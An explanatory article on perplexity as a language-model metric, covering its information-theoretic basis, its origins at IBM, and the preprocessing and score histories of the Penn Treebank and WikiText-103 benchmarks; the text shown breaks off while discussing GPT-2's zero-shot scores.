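# Standard perplexity benchmarks for language models: Penn Treebank, WikiText-103 and C4

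## What perplexity is and why it is measured on held-out text

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gives to each unit of the text, so lower is better. For decades researchers have reported it on a few shared test texts, mainly Penn Treebank (newspaper articles), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) and C4 (filtered web pages).

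The measure dates from the 1970s and is still used at the largest AI companies. In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposed it as a metric for comparing models from different developers and informing shared safety standards. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the idea in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), but objected that scores also vary with how a model splits up text, the training method and the data. Using a shared test text at least means that every model is scored on the same words.

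### What a language model outputs

A language model takes a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every unit that could come next. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully ...", where "blue" or "clear" should get far more probability than "refrigerator". The probabilities add up to 1, so a model can raise one only by lowering others.

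The units are tokens, and a model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can use. In many older models each token was a whole word, so words outside the vocabulary needed special handling. Current models mostly use pieces of words. They split a rare surname into several short tokens, down to single letters if necessary, so any test text can be represented with tokens from the vocabulary.

For models that predict from left to right, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of each token given the tokens before it. According to Hugging Face's documentation page *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, perplexity is not well defined for masked models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides.

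A model learns its probabilities in pretraining. As *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes, the developer starts with random parameters, has the model predict each token of a real text from the tokens before it, computes how bad the predictions were, and adjusts the parameters to make the text more probable. Repeating this over a very large collection of text produces a base model. Any further training, such as training to follow instructions, comes later.

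### Loss and perplexity

The number that pretraining drives down is the loss, also known as cross-entropy or log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens, x₁ to x_N, the definitions are:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

perplexity = exp(loss)

Here p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and the sum runs over all N positions. The formula does not directly use the probabilities of tokens that did not occur.

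*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Base-2 logarithms make the arithmetic easy and give the loss in bits. Suppose a model gives the sentence's four tokens the following probabilities.

| Token | Probability | Cost in bits (−log₂ of the probability) |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1/2 | 1 |
| really | 1/4 | 2 |
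| like | 1/8 | 3 |
| chocolate | 1/8 | 3 |

The total is 9 bits, or 2.25 bits per token. The perplexity is 2 to the power 2.25, about 4.76. With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.56 per token and the perplexity is e to the power 1.56, also about 4.76. The base does not matter as long as the logarithm and the exponential use the same one.

As Greene explains, a token's loss in bits is the minimum number of bits needed to encode it for a recipient who has the same model, and practical coding methods come within a couple of bits of the total for a long text. Predicting a text well is therefore equivalent to compressing it well, and Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

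A perplexity of k corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among k equally likely options. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would score 4. One that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would score 50,000, and a perfect predictor would score 1. Raschka cautions that the "number of choices" is only an intuition, because the spread of probabilities varies widely between positions. The reciprocal of the perplexity is also not the share of tokens that a model would guess correctly. If one of two outcomes has a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.38 and its reciprocal is 0.72, but always guessing the more likely outcome is correct 90% of the time.

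Because the loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities, a single token given a very low probability can raise perplexity a lot. If the model in the example had given "chocolate" a probability of 1/1,024 instead of 1/8, the total would have risen from 9 to 16 bits and the perplexity from 4.76 to 16. A probability of zero for any token that occurs makes the perplexity infinite. To avoid this, older, count-based models had to reserve a little probability for word sequences absent from their training text.

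The choice of token also affects perplexity. If the same total loss is divided among more, shorter tokens, the perplexity per token is lower even though the model predicts the text no better. To compare models with different vocabularies, the loss must be divided by something that doesn't depend on the tokenizer, such as the size of the text in bytes.

### Entropy as a floor

Part of the loss comes from the text itself. Most sentences can continue in several ways, and no amount of training removes that openness. Let p(x) be the true probability that token x comes next in a given context, and q(x) the probability that the model gives it. Since log q(x) equals log p(x) minus log [p(x)/q(x)], the expected loss splits in two:

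−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The sums run over the whole vocabulary. The quantity −Σ p(x) log p(x) is the entropy of the source, which depends only on the text. The remaining term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model from the source, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the true ones.

A toy language of three colour words, from Jurafsky and Martin, shows how expected loss splits into entropy and divergence. The source produces "red" with probability 0.8, and "green" and "blue" with probability 0.1 each, so its entropy is 0.92 bits per word. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has an expected loss of 1.58 bits per word, of which 0.66 is divergence, and a perplexity of 3. A model with the true probabilities has a perplexity of 1.89, and no model can do better over a long text. On a short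 text, a model can score lower by chance, which is one reason to use a large test set. For example, the second model would have a perplexity of 1.25 on a text of five reds in a row.

No model can therefore reach a perplexity of 1 on real text, unless it has in effect memorised that text. The lowest achievable perplexity is unknown because the true probabilities of English are unknown, so we cannot tell from a measured loss of, say, 3 how much of it a better model could remove. The theory is also idealised, because the theorem that allows one long text to stand in for the whole source assumes statistics that stay the same over time. Jurafsky and Martin note that natural language does not meet that condition.

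Not knowing the entropy of the text matters little when comparing two models on the same corpus. The entropy is the same for both, so it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other, leaving the difference in their divergence. Different corpora can have different entropies, so a worse model can get a better score. For example, a perfect model of a source with 4 bits of entropy per token has a perplexity of 16, while a model whose loss is 1 bit above the entropy of a source with 2 bits per token has a perplexity of 8. A perplexity of 20 on Penn Treebank therefore cannot be ranked against one of 15 on WikiText-103, even for the same model.

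### Origins in information theory and speech recognition

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon tried to measure the entropy of English, which sets the lowest possible perplexity, by using a person as the predictor. The subject guessed an unfamiliar passage one character at a time, with the space treated as a 27th letter, and in one run got 89 of 129 characters right. In a second version, the subject guessed each character until correct, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. Of 102 characters, 79 took one guess and eight took more than five.

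Shannon saw that the list of guess numbers contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the subject could reconstruct the text from the list. The list is mostly ones, so it is highly compressible, and Shannon used the frequencies of the numbers to derive bounds on the entropy of the original text. When the subject could see the 100 preceding letters, the lower bound was 0.6 bits per character and the upper bound was 1.3. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.76 bits per character.

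At Shannon's average of 4.5 letters per word, plus a space, that is very roughly a perplexity of 10 to 140 per word. Shannon acknowledged considerable sampling error and thought that structure across paragraphs and chapters might make English more predictable still. Newspaper writing, scientific work and poetry were generally somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary prose, which is early experimental evidence that the lowest achievable perplexity depends on the kind of text.

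The name "perplexity" came from IBM, where Fred Jelinek and colleagues needed a way to measure how difficult a speech recognition task was. In 1977 they argued that vocabulary size was a poor guide, and so was the branching factor, the number of words that can follow at a given point. In their table, a task from Carnegie Mellon University had 1,011 words and a branching factor of 35, while IBM's "Raleigh" task had 250 words and a branching factor of about 7. Yet Raleigh had the higher perplexity per word, 7.74 compared with 6.41, because perplexity depends on how likely each continuation is.

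Jelinek and colleagues used perplexity to measure the difficulty of a speech recognition task, and its logarithm was the entropy of the recogniser's grammar. Today perplexity is measured for a particular model on a particular text, so it also includes how far the model diverges from the distribution that produced the text.

By 1992 another IBM group had turned the measure into something close to a modern benchmark. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues computed the loss of a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, and obtained 1.75 bits per character. The loss of any model is an upper bound on the entropy, so a better model would tighten the estimate. The group suggested the Brown Corpus, a million words of varied American English, as the standard text for measuring progress, and hoped for "a series of steadily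 decreasing bounds".

### Training, validation and test text

This assumes that the model has not learned from the test text. Pretraining directly lowers the loss on the training text, and that loss can keep falling while the model only memorises. A model that had memorised its training text word for word would have a perplexity close to 1 on it but might be useless on any other text. Researchers therefore divide a corpus into three parts. The model learns from the training set. Researchers use the validation set, or development set, for checks during development, such as choosing between two designs or deciding when to stop training. They keep the test set aside for the final score.

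Researchers compare model variants on a validation set because repeated testing also leaks information. A researcher who tries fifty variants on the test set and keeps the best has tuned the model to that text without training on it. Jurafsky and Martin therefore advise running the test once or very few times. A public benchmark can hardly meet that standard, because even if each team tests only once, hundreds of teams use the same small test set over many years and copy the designs that score well on it.

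Held-out text must also resemble the text the model will be used on. Jurafsky and Martin recommend testing a system that transcribes chemistry lectures on chemistry lectures. General-purpose models have no such obvious test set. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) observe that evaluations commonly report one perplexity for an entire held-out dataset, even though any such dataset mixes many kinds of language. Their benchmark, Paloma, covers 546 domains of English and code because a model that fits one kind of text well may not fit another.

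### Training on the benchmark or scoring zero-shot

A standard corpus with a training portion allows two different experiments. In the older one, the researcher trains a new model on the training portion and scores it on the test portion. Jurafsky and Martin did this with the Wall Street Journal, training three models on 38 million words and testing them on 1.5 million. A model that used only the frequency of each word had a perplexity of 962. Also using the preceding word lowered it to 170, and using the two preceding words lowered it to 109. All three models learned from the same text, so the improvement must come from their design.

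The other experiment takes an existing model, trained on a different and usually much larger collection, and scores it on the test portion without further training. The result is called zero-shot perplexity, and OpenAI reported it for GPT-2 on WikiText-103 and other corpora in 2019. A zero-shot score reflects everything that went into the model, including its size and its developer's choice of data. The model has the advantage of far more training text, but it has not been trained specifically on the benchmark's genre or formatting. This disadvantage can be large. Jurafsky and Martin found that small models trained on Shakespeare and on the Wall Street Journal generated sentences with almost no phrases in common.

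Suppose a small model trained on WikiText-103 and a large web-trained model scored zero-shot both reach a word-level perplexity of 20 on the WikiText-103 test set. They predict the test articles equally well on average, but this is not evidence that the two designs are equally good, because the small model learned from about a hundred million words and the large one from perhaps thousands of times as many. "Zero-shot" also means only that the large model was not trained specifically on the benchmark, and its web training data may well contain the same Wikipedia articles.

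## Penn Treebank: newspaper text reduced to ten thousand words

Penn Treebank began as a resource for studying grammar. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English, each labelled with its part of speech. For over half of the text, the team also marked how the words group into phrases and clauses. A program annotated each sentence first, and a person corrected the result. The sources ranged from scientific abstracts and IBM manuals to passages by Herman Melville, but the largest was newswire from Dow Jones, the publisher of the Wall Street Journal. The team wanted the labels mainly for building and comparing parsers, programs that work out the grammatical structure of a sentence.

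The language-modelling benchmark uses only the Wall Street Journal articles. *Treebank-3* (Marcus, Santorini and colleagues, 1999), a later release of the corpus, puts this portion at one million words from 1989. The project chose its 2,499 stories from a three-year collection of 98,732.

### How the articles became a prediction test

In 1998, Chelba and Jelinek, in *Refinement of a Structured Language Model*, used these articles to test a model that predicts words with the help of grammar. Jelinek's group at IBM had introduced perplexity two decades earlier. In their example, a contract "ended with a loss of 7 cents after trading" at a low price. A trigram model has to predict "after" from "7 cents", because the better clue, "contract ended", is too far back. Their model needed parsed sentences to learn such links, so they used the million words that annotators had parsed by hand. Although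 that took a lot of annotation, it is very little text for learning to predict English.

Chelba and Jelinek split the text by the Treebank's numbered sections, and later researchers kept the split. The sentence counts below come from Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Penn Treebank*.

| Part | Sections | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 00–20 | 929,564 | 42,068 |
| Validation | 21–22 | 73,760 | 3,370 |
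| Test | 23–24 | 82,430 | 3,761 |

Some papers give smaller totals for the same files. *Progress and Tradeoffs in Neural Language Models* (Tang and Lin, 2018), for example, reports 887,000, 70,000 and 78,000. The difference matches the number of sentences, because the larger totals count an end-of-sentence marker as a word that the model has to predict. If a model has a perplexity of 60 with the markers counted, dividing the same total loss by the smaller count gives 73.

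Tomáš Mikolov put the prepared files on a web page, and researchers usually credit the benchmark version to him, but the preprocessing is older. Roark's *Probabilistic top-down parsing and language modeling* (2001) describes the text that Chelba and Jelinek used as a more "speech-like" Treebank, without punctuation, with every number replaced by N and with a vocabulary of 10,000 words. This format suited speech recognition, since people do not pronounce punctuation marks. In *Extensions of Recurrent Neural Network Language Model* (2011), Mikolov, Kombrink and colleagues wrote that they processed the data exactly as earlier researchers had.

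### What the preparation did to the text

The first sentence of the Wall Street Journal portion shows the effect.

Before: Pierre Vinken, 61 years old, will join the board as a nonexecutive director Nov. 29.

After: pierre &lt;unk&gt; N years old will join the board as a nonexecutive director nov. N

According to *Language modeling*, an NLP-progress page that collects published scores, preprocessing lowercased the text, replaced numbers with N and removed punctuation. It then kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced all others with the unknown-word marker, &lt;unk&gt;.

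Lower-casing means that a model never has to predict whether a word starts with a capital. It also merges words that only the capital distinguishes, such as "May" and "may" or "Bush" and "bush". The model loses useful context too, because a capital in the middle of a sentence usually signals a name, which makes another name or a verb more likely to follow.

Removing punctuation takes away some fairly easy predictions, such as the comma after "61 years old", along with information about where phrases begin and end. Roark found that a parser identified 85.2% of the annotators' phrases in the original text, but 82.4% in a version with no punctuation and with N for numbers. The full stop in "nov.", the dollar sign and the apostrophes in contractions remain. The Treebank splits contractions in two, so "won't" becomes "wo" and "n't", and any model that has learned the pattern can predict the second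 half with almost no uncertainty.

Replacing numbers with N makes prediction much easier. After "nov.", a model can assign N a probability close to 1, whereas choosing among 30 equally likely days would give a loss of 3.4. The replacement also means the benchmark cannot test anything that depends on a number's value, such as whether a model would predict that a director is 61 or 610 years old.

The limit on vocabulary has a similar effect on names and technical terms. A model gets full credit for predicting that some rare word follows "pierre", and the test does not check whether it could have produced "Vinken". The marker that replaces rare words makes up about 4.8% of the text, nearly as much as "the", which Mikolov and colleagues estimate at about 5%. If "Vinken" and the name of a company both become this marker, the model also cannot tell from a later occurrence which of them the article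 is about.

### Scores from 1998 to 2022

The preparation gave everyone the same text and vocabulary. Mikolov, Deoras and colleagues (2011), in *Empirical Evaluation and Combination of Advanced Language Modeling Techniques*, called such agreement "quite rare" in the field, which let them compare a dozen kinds of model directly. The table gives some test scores from then and later, and the figures from 2017 onwards come from NLP-progress. The last column is for models that keep learning during the test.

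| Year | Model | Perplexity, fixed weights | Perplexity, dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Trigram | 167.1 | – |
| 2011 | Five-gram | 141.2 | – |
| 2011 | Recurrent network | 124.7 | 123.2 |
| 2014 | LSTM with dropout | 78.4 | – |
| 2017 | AWD-LSTM | 57.3 | 51.1 |
| 2018 | AWD-LSTM with mixture of softmaxes | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| 2022 | Mogrifier RLSTM | 47.9 | 42.9 |

Most of these models are recurrent networks, which process one word at a time and carry forward a summary of the preceding text. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network with memory cells that can hold information over many words. In principle, it can use far more context than a five-gram model, which uses only the previous four words, but it could also easily memorise this corpus's training text. The word-level network in Graves's *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013) had about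 54 million adjustable weights, more than fifty for every word of training text.

The large drop in 2014 came from controlling that memorisation with dropout, which blanks out a random part of the signal during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any single unit. Earlier attempts had worked badly because the noise also damaged the network's memory. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals, 2014) applied dropout only to the connections between layers, not to those that carry memory from word to word. Without dropout, larger networks overfitted, so the best one had 200 units per layer and a perplexity of 114.5. With dropout, a network with 1,500 units per layer reached 78.4. Averaging the predictions of 38 such networks lowered this to 68.7.

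AWD-LSTM, a three-layer LSTM, added several more techniques of this kind. The mixture of softmaxes changed the model's last step instead. It computes several probability distributions over the vocabulary, rather than the usual one, and takes their weighted average, which lets the model represent more varied patterns of probability.

Progress looks larger when measured in perplexity than in loss. From the trigram of 1998 to the best score of 2022, perplexity fell by 74% but loss by only 27%. Mikolov and colleagues had warned against reporting improvements as percentages of perplexity, since a 20% reduction lowers loss by 4.8% for a model that starts at a perplexity of 100 and by 3.6% for one that starts at 500. Guessing the next word improved even less. Tang and Lin compared a five-gram model with a perplexity of 141.5 to a recurrent network with a perplexity of 56.8. The correct word was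 among the top three guesses 36.7% of the time for the five-gram model and 44.7% for the network.

### Dynamic evaluation

Normally a model's weights stay fixed during a test. In dynamic evaluation, the model predicts a short stretch of the test text, and its loss on that stretch counts toward the score. The researcher then trains the model on that stretch, usually with one small adjustment to the weights, before moving on to the next. By the end of the test set, the model has trained on nearly all of it.

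Adapting the model during testing does not give it the answers in advance, because each word is scored before the model learns from it. If the text were compressed using the model, a recipient with the same starting model could decode the first stretch, make the same adjustment and carry on. Adaptation helps because an article about a takeover, for example, keeps using the same names and terms, and a model that has just adjusted to them gives them a higher probability. Mikolov and colleagues noted that after a sudden change of topic, the unadapted model may do better for several sentences.

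Score lists separate results that use dynamic evaluation because they measure both how well a model predicts and how quickly it adapts to this particular sequence of articles. The method can also be added to almost any network. It lowered the perplexity of AWD-LSTM by 6.2 points and that of the mixture of softmaxes by 6.7. In a single ranking, AWD-LSTM with dynamic evaluation (51.1) would come ahead of the mixture of softmaxes without it (54.4), although the mixture is better when both models get the same treatment. NLP-progress marks many such scores with an asterisk. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), another list, leaves out all methods that use statistics of the test data. This also excludes caches, which raise the probability of recently seen words without changing any weights.

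### How much of the progress was tuning

By 2017, new architectures appeared to perform much better than the ordinary LSTM. Recurrent highway networks, which do several steps of processing for each word, had reached a perplexity of 65.4, and NAS, a design found by automated search on this same corpus, had reached 62.4. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) suspected that the comparisons were unfair, because teams had put different amounts of effort and computing power into choosing settings such as the learning rate and dropout.

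They gave all three designs the same budgets, 10 million or 24 million weights, and the same automatic tuner. The tuner trained a model with one group of settings, checked its validation perplexity and used the result to choose what to try next. For one of the LSTMs it ran about 1,500 trials. The best test scores were:

| Design | 10 million weights | 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 59.6 | 58.3 |
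| NAS | 62.7 | 59.7 |
| Recurrent highway network | 63.5 | 62.2 |

The LSTM, the oldest design, had the lowest perplexity at both sizes, and even the small LSTM beat the published scores of both newer designs. All three designs improved on their earlier results, but the LSTM improved most. Melis and colleagues thought this was most likely because the inventors of the highway network had tuned their own design more carefully than the LSTM they compared it with, but could not rule out that their own set-up happened to favour LSTMs. Tuning alone also does not explain the whole improvement on Zaremba's 78.4, since Melis and colleagues used newer forms of dropout and shared one table of word representations between the network's input and output. Removing that sharing alone raised perplexity by about 5 points.

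To find the smallest meaningful difference in perplexity, they retrained their best models from different random starting points. The scores varied by about 0.4 on Penn Treebank, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 was statistically robust for models trained in this way. Changing the number of text streams processed at once during the test also moved the result by 0.3. A half-point improvement from a single run was therefore weak evidence of a better model.

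Settings that suit Penn Treebank also transfer poorly. On WikiText-2, a Wikipedia corpus about twice its size, a one-layer LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 with the Penn Treebank settings and 65.9 after tuning on WikiText-2. NAS, which was close to the LSTM on Penn Treebank, fell almost four points behind on WikiText-2. Melis and colleagues suggested that the automated search might have fitted the design to Penn Treebank. Years of repeated testing on the same 82,430 words could have had a similar effect on human designs. In a 2011 experiment, Mikolov and colleagues set the weights of a combined model on the test set because they lacked validation results for some of its parts. They considered this harmless because the validation and test texts were so similar.

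### Zero-shot scores of GPT-2 and GPT-3

All of these models learned from the corpus's own training portion. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages and tested it on Penn Treebank zero-shot, without further training. The largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, reached a perplexity of 35.8, compared with 46.5 for the best earlier result that OpenAI cited. In 2020, GPT-3 reached 20.5. OpenAI left out the other traditional language-modelling corpora when reporting GPT-3's perplexity because its training data might have contained them.

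The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million weights, did much worse, at 65.9. The 24-million-weight LSTM from Melis and colleagues had scored 58.3 after training on less than a million words. The preparation of the text probably explains much of the difference. A model trained on ordinary writing gives high probability to a capital in "Nov." and a day after it, and very little to the letter N. It also gives probability to commas, which the prepared text doesn't contain. Above all, the unknown-word marker is almost absent from ordinary writing. OpenAI found it only 26 times in 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text.

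A rough calculation shows how much this can raise perplexity. Suppose that one word in twenty is the marker, and that a model trained on the corpus gives it a probability of 1/20 each time, while a web-trained model gives it one in a million. The web-trained model's loss is then 10.8 nats higher on each marker. Averaged over all words, the difference is 0.54 nats, which multiplies its perplexity by 1.7 even if it predicts every other word equally well.

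The real penalty should shrink as the test goes on, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 can use hundreds of preceding words to adapt to the odd format. Larger models tend to adapt better, so some of the improvement from 65.9 to 20.5 may reflect faster adjustment to the format rather than better prediction of English. OpenAI reduced the mismatch for GPT-2 with detokenisers, rules that undo some of the preparation, but these cannot recover deleted commas or the surnames that the marker replaced.

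Zero-shot scores on this version therefore probably understate how well such models predict newspaper prose. The Treebank's distributor also supplies the raw text of all 2,499 stories, with names, numbers and punctuation intact. A researcher could score a current model on the raw text, but the result would not be comparable with published Penn Treebank scores.

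## WikiText-103: Wikipedia articles for testing longer context

When an article introduces a person, a reader can often predict that person's name several paragraphs later. This is hard for a recurrent network, which must keep the name in memory through every word in between. In *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016) built a model that could also copy any of the previous 100 words, and wanted a benchmark where this ability would matter.

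Penn Treebank was poorly suited to testing longer context. Its 10,000-word vocabulary leaves out most surnames, and its text is lower-cased, so the company name "Integrated" becomes the same word as the adjective in "integrated circuits". Merity and colleagues therefore released two corpora of Wikipedia articles, WikiText-103, with 103 million words of training text, and the much smaller WikiText-2. Letting their network copy words from earlier in the text lowered its perplexity by 12% on Penn Treebank, from 80.6 to 70.9, and by 20% on WikiText-2, from 100.9 to 80.8.

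### How the corpus was built

Merity and colleagues used only articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated Good (23,805) or Featured (4,790). Editors give these ratings to articles they consider well written, accurate, broad and stable, so the corpus is more polished than Wikipedia as a whole. The team removed sections that were mainly lists and replaced mathematical formulas with a marker. They then ran the text through the Moses tokeniser, a program from machine translation research that separates punctuation from words.

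WikiText-103 keeps capitals, punctuation and numbers, and leaves each article whole. The unknown-word marker, &lt;unk&gt;, replaces only words that occur fewer than three times. The word counts below include punctuation marks and line breaks.

| | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 600 | 28,475 |
| Training words | 2,088,628 | 103,227,021 |
| Validation words (60 articles) | 217,646 | 217,646 |
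| Test words (60 articles) | 245,569 | 245,569 |
| Vocabulary | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Words replaced by the marker | 2.6% | 0.4% |

An average test article is about 4,100 words long, so a model has plenty of earlier text to draw on.

WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 have the same validation and test articles, so they can be used to measure the effect of more training text. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) reports a perplexity of 99.3 for an LSTM trained on WikiText-2 and 48.7 for one trained on WikiText-103.

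The test files differ slightly, however, because each corpus has its own vocabulary, and WikiText-2 replaces many more rare words with the marker. *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) reports 11,540 markers in the WikiText-2 validation text, or 5.3% of the words. That is slightly more than in Penn Treebank and about twice the published rate, which probably describes the training text. The LSTM trained on WikiText-2 thus had the higher perplexity even though it had fewer rare words to predict.

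### The One Billion Word Benchmark

A larger public benchmark already existed. In *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*, Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) started from 2.9 billion words of text, much of it news, that a machine translation workshop had published. They removed duplicate sentences, which left about 830 million words, then shuffled the sentences and set aside about 160,000 words as the test set. The vocabulary has 793,471 words, and the unknown-word marker replaces only 0.28% of the test text.

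The One Billion Word Benchmark is much larger than Penn Treebank and has a much larger vocabulary, but its sentences are shuffled, which removes all context beyond the sentence. If a test sentence begins "She resigned in", the sentences that said who she was and what job she held are somewhere else in the file. The sentences were already in random order in the source data, and Chelba and colleagues warned that the benchmark was not useful for testing models that use context across sentence boundaries.

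An experiment in *N-gram Language Modeling using Recurrent Neural Network Estimation* (2017) confirmed this. Clearing an LSTM's memory at the end of every sentence hardly changed its perplexity, and treating the sentences as independent lowered it slightly.

Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) added in *No News is Good News* that the benchmark's news is ageing. They found that scores get worse over time as models' training text diverges from it, even if the models are no worse at predicting language in general.

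### What remains of the preparation

WikiText is closer to ordinary writing than Penn Treebank, but the preparation still left marks. A sample on the dataset page of Salesforce, the company that owned Merity's laboratory, begins:

The gold dollar or gold one @-@ dollar piece was a coin ...

The tokeniser puts spaces around punctuation, and the @ signs show where it split a hyphenated word or a number.

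| In the corpus | In ordinary writing |
|---|---|
| one @-@ dollar | one-dollar |
| 8 @,@ 600 | 8,600 |
| 2 @.@ 9 in | 2.9 in |
| device 's screen | device's screen |
| = Gold dollar = | Gold dollar (article title) |
| = = = Sinclair Scientific Programmable = = = | Sinclair Scientific Programmable (section heading) |

Each piece counts as a word, so "2.9" is three words and the section heading in the last row is nine. In the WikiText-2 validation text, the equals sign alone occurs 2,884 times, or 1.3% of all words. A model trained on the corpus can learn that a heading that opens with three equals signs also closes with three, and predict the closing signs with almost no loss. Such easy predictions lower the average loss, so a "word-level" perplexity on WikiText is not quite a perplexity per ordinary English word.

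Salesforce distributes both corpora in two forms. The processed, or word-level, release replaces rare words with an unknown-word marker, and the standard scores are computed on it. The "raw" release keeps the rare words but is already split into tokens, so it still has the spaced punctuation and the @ signs. Salesforce intended the raw release only for character-level models and for making new datasets.

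Scores on the raw and processed releases are not interchangeable. On the raw text, a model must predict the actual rare names instead of the marker that replaces them in the processed text. This is harder for a model trained on the processed text, but it may well be easier for a model trained on web pages, where the marker hardly ever appears.

### The record from 2016 to 2023

All the models in this table learned only from the WikiText-103 training portion.

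| Year | Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | LSTM | 48.7 |
| 2016 | LSTM with a cache of 2,000 words | 40.8 |
| 2016 | Gated convolutional network | 37.2 |
| 2018 | Quasi-recurrent network | 33.0 |
| 2018 | Transformer-XL | 18.3 |
| 2019 | Transformer with nearest-neighbour retrieval (kNN-LM) | 16.1 |
| 2019 | kNN-LM with a cache | 15.79 |

The cache uses the fact that words tend to recur within an article. Grave and colleagues give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8% of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers but only 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole. Their cache stores the network's internal state at each recent position and the word that came next. When the current state resembles a stored one, the cache raises the probability of the word stored with it.

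A cache of 100 words lowered the LSTM's perplexity from 48.7 to 44.8, and a cache of 2,000 words lowered it to 40.8. The two caches differ only in how far back they reach, so the further drop of four points shows that words more than 100 positions back help prediction on this corpus.

Most of the benefit comes from names. When *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* added a similar cache to an LSTM on WikiText-2, the loss on "Churchill" fell by an average of 6.2 across its 137 occurrences, which corresponds to a probability about 500 times higher. Predictions of commas and common words such as "of" became slightly worse.

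A model can still get a low perplexity without long context. *Language Modeling with Gated Convolutional Networks* (2016) used a network that predicts each word from a fixed window of preceding words, with gates that control which information passes to the next layer. The model processed each paragraph separately, so it could not use earlier paragraphs. It still reached a perplexity of 37.2, which beat the LSTM with the 2,000-word cache. Better prediction from nearby words can lower perplexity more than a longer memory does, and the overall score does not show which of the two caused an improvement.

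Perplexity also depended on computing power. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) lists a perplexity of 44.9 for a gated convolutional network trained on one graphics processor and 37.2 for one trained on four. The paper's own quasi-recurrent network reached 33.0 on one processor. The team chose this design, which does less of its computation one word at a time, because an LSTM was three times slower.

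Transformers brought the largest drop in perplexity. Their self-attention lets each position draw directly on earlier positions instead of relying on a summary passed along word by word, so a transformer can learn to copy recent words without a cache. Adding a cache to one lowered its perplexity by only 2%, from 18.65 to 18.27, compared with 16% for the LSTM.

### How nearest-neighbour retrieval works

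In *Generalization through Memorization*, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019) extended the cache from the recent test text to the whole training set. They first ran a trained transformer of 247 million weights over the training text once, without changing the weights. At each of the 103 million positions, they stored a list of 1,024 numbers representing the preceding context, along with the next word.

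During the test, the system represents the current context in the same way and finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to it. Each of these votes for the word that followed it, and closer contexts get more weight:

p_kNN(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−d(kᵢ, f(x)))

Here f(x) is the representation of the current context x, kᵢ is a stored representation, and d is the squared distance between them. The sum runs over the retrieved contexts that were followed by the word y. The final probability is a weighted average of the vote and the transformer's own prediction:

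p(y | x) = λ p_kNN(y | x) + (1 − λ) p_LM(y | x)

The best value of λ on the validation text was 0.25. If the transformer gives the correct word a probability of 0.02 and the retrieved contexts give it 0.6, the weighted average is 0.165, which lowers the loss on that word by 2.1. If none of the retrieved contexts was followed by the correct word, its probability falls to three quarters of the transformer's, which raises the loss by 0.29. Retrieval can therefore lower the average loss even if it fails fairly often.

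Retrieval reduced test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12. Adding a cache of recent test text reduced it further to 15.79, the figure often quoted. Khandelwal and colleagues found that retrieval helped most with rare patterns, such as facts, names and sentences that nearly duplicate a training sentence. Adding an ordinary n-gram model, which can only match identical words, to the transformer reduced perplexity by just 0.2 points.

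Given these near-duplicates, the method might mainly exploit repetition within Wikipedia, where editors reuse paragraphs across related articles. Khandelwal and colleagues tested this on a collection of books, where retrieval also lowered perplexity, from 11.89 to 10.89. The improvement was smaller than on WikiText-103, which suggests that repetition may explain part of the gain on WikiText-103, but not all of it.

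Larger models benefit less from retrieval, presumably because they store more of the rare patterns in their own weights. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023), retrieval from WikiText-103 lowered perplexity by 19% for a GPT-2 model with 82 million weights and by 8% for one with 774 million.

Researchers continued to train models on the corpus after 2019. *Advancing State of the Art in Language Modeling* (2023) reached a perplexity of 13.29 with a weighted average of the predictions of several published models, giving kNN-LM more than half of the weight.

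### GPT-2 and zero-shot scoring

By then zero-shot scoring had produced lower perplexities. Radford, Wu and colleagues tested GPT-2 on WikiText-103 and several other corpora in the 2019 paper that introduced the model, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. They had trained it on about eight million web pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, leaving out all Wikipedia pages because many benchmarks draw on Wikipedia.

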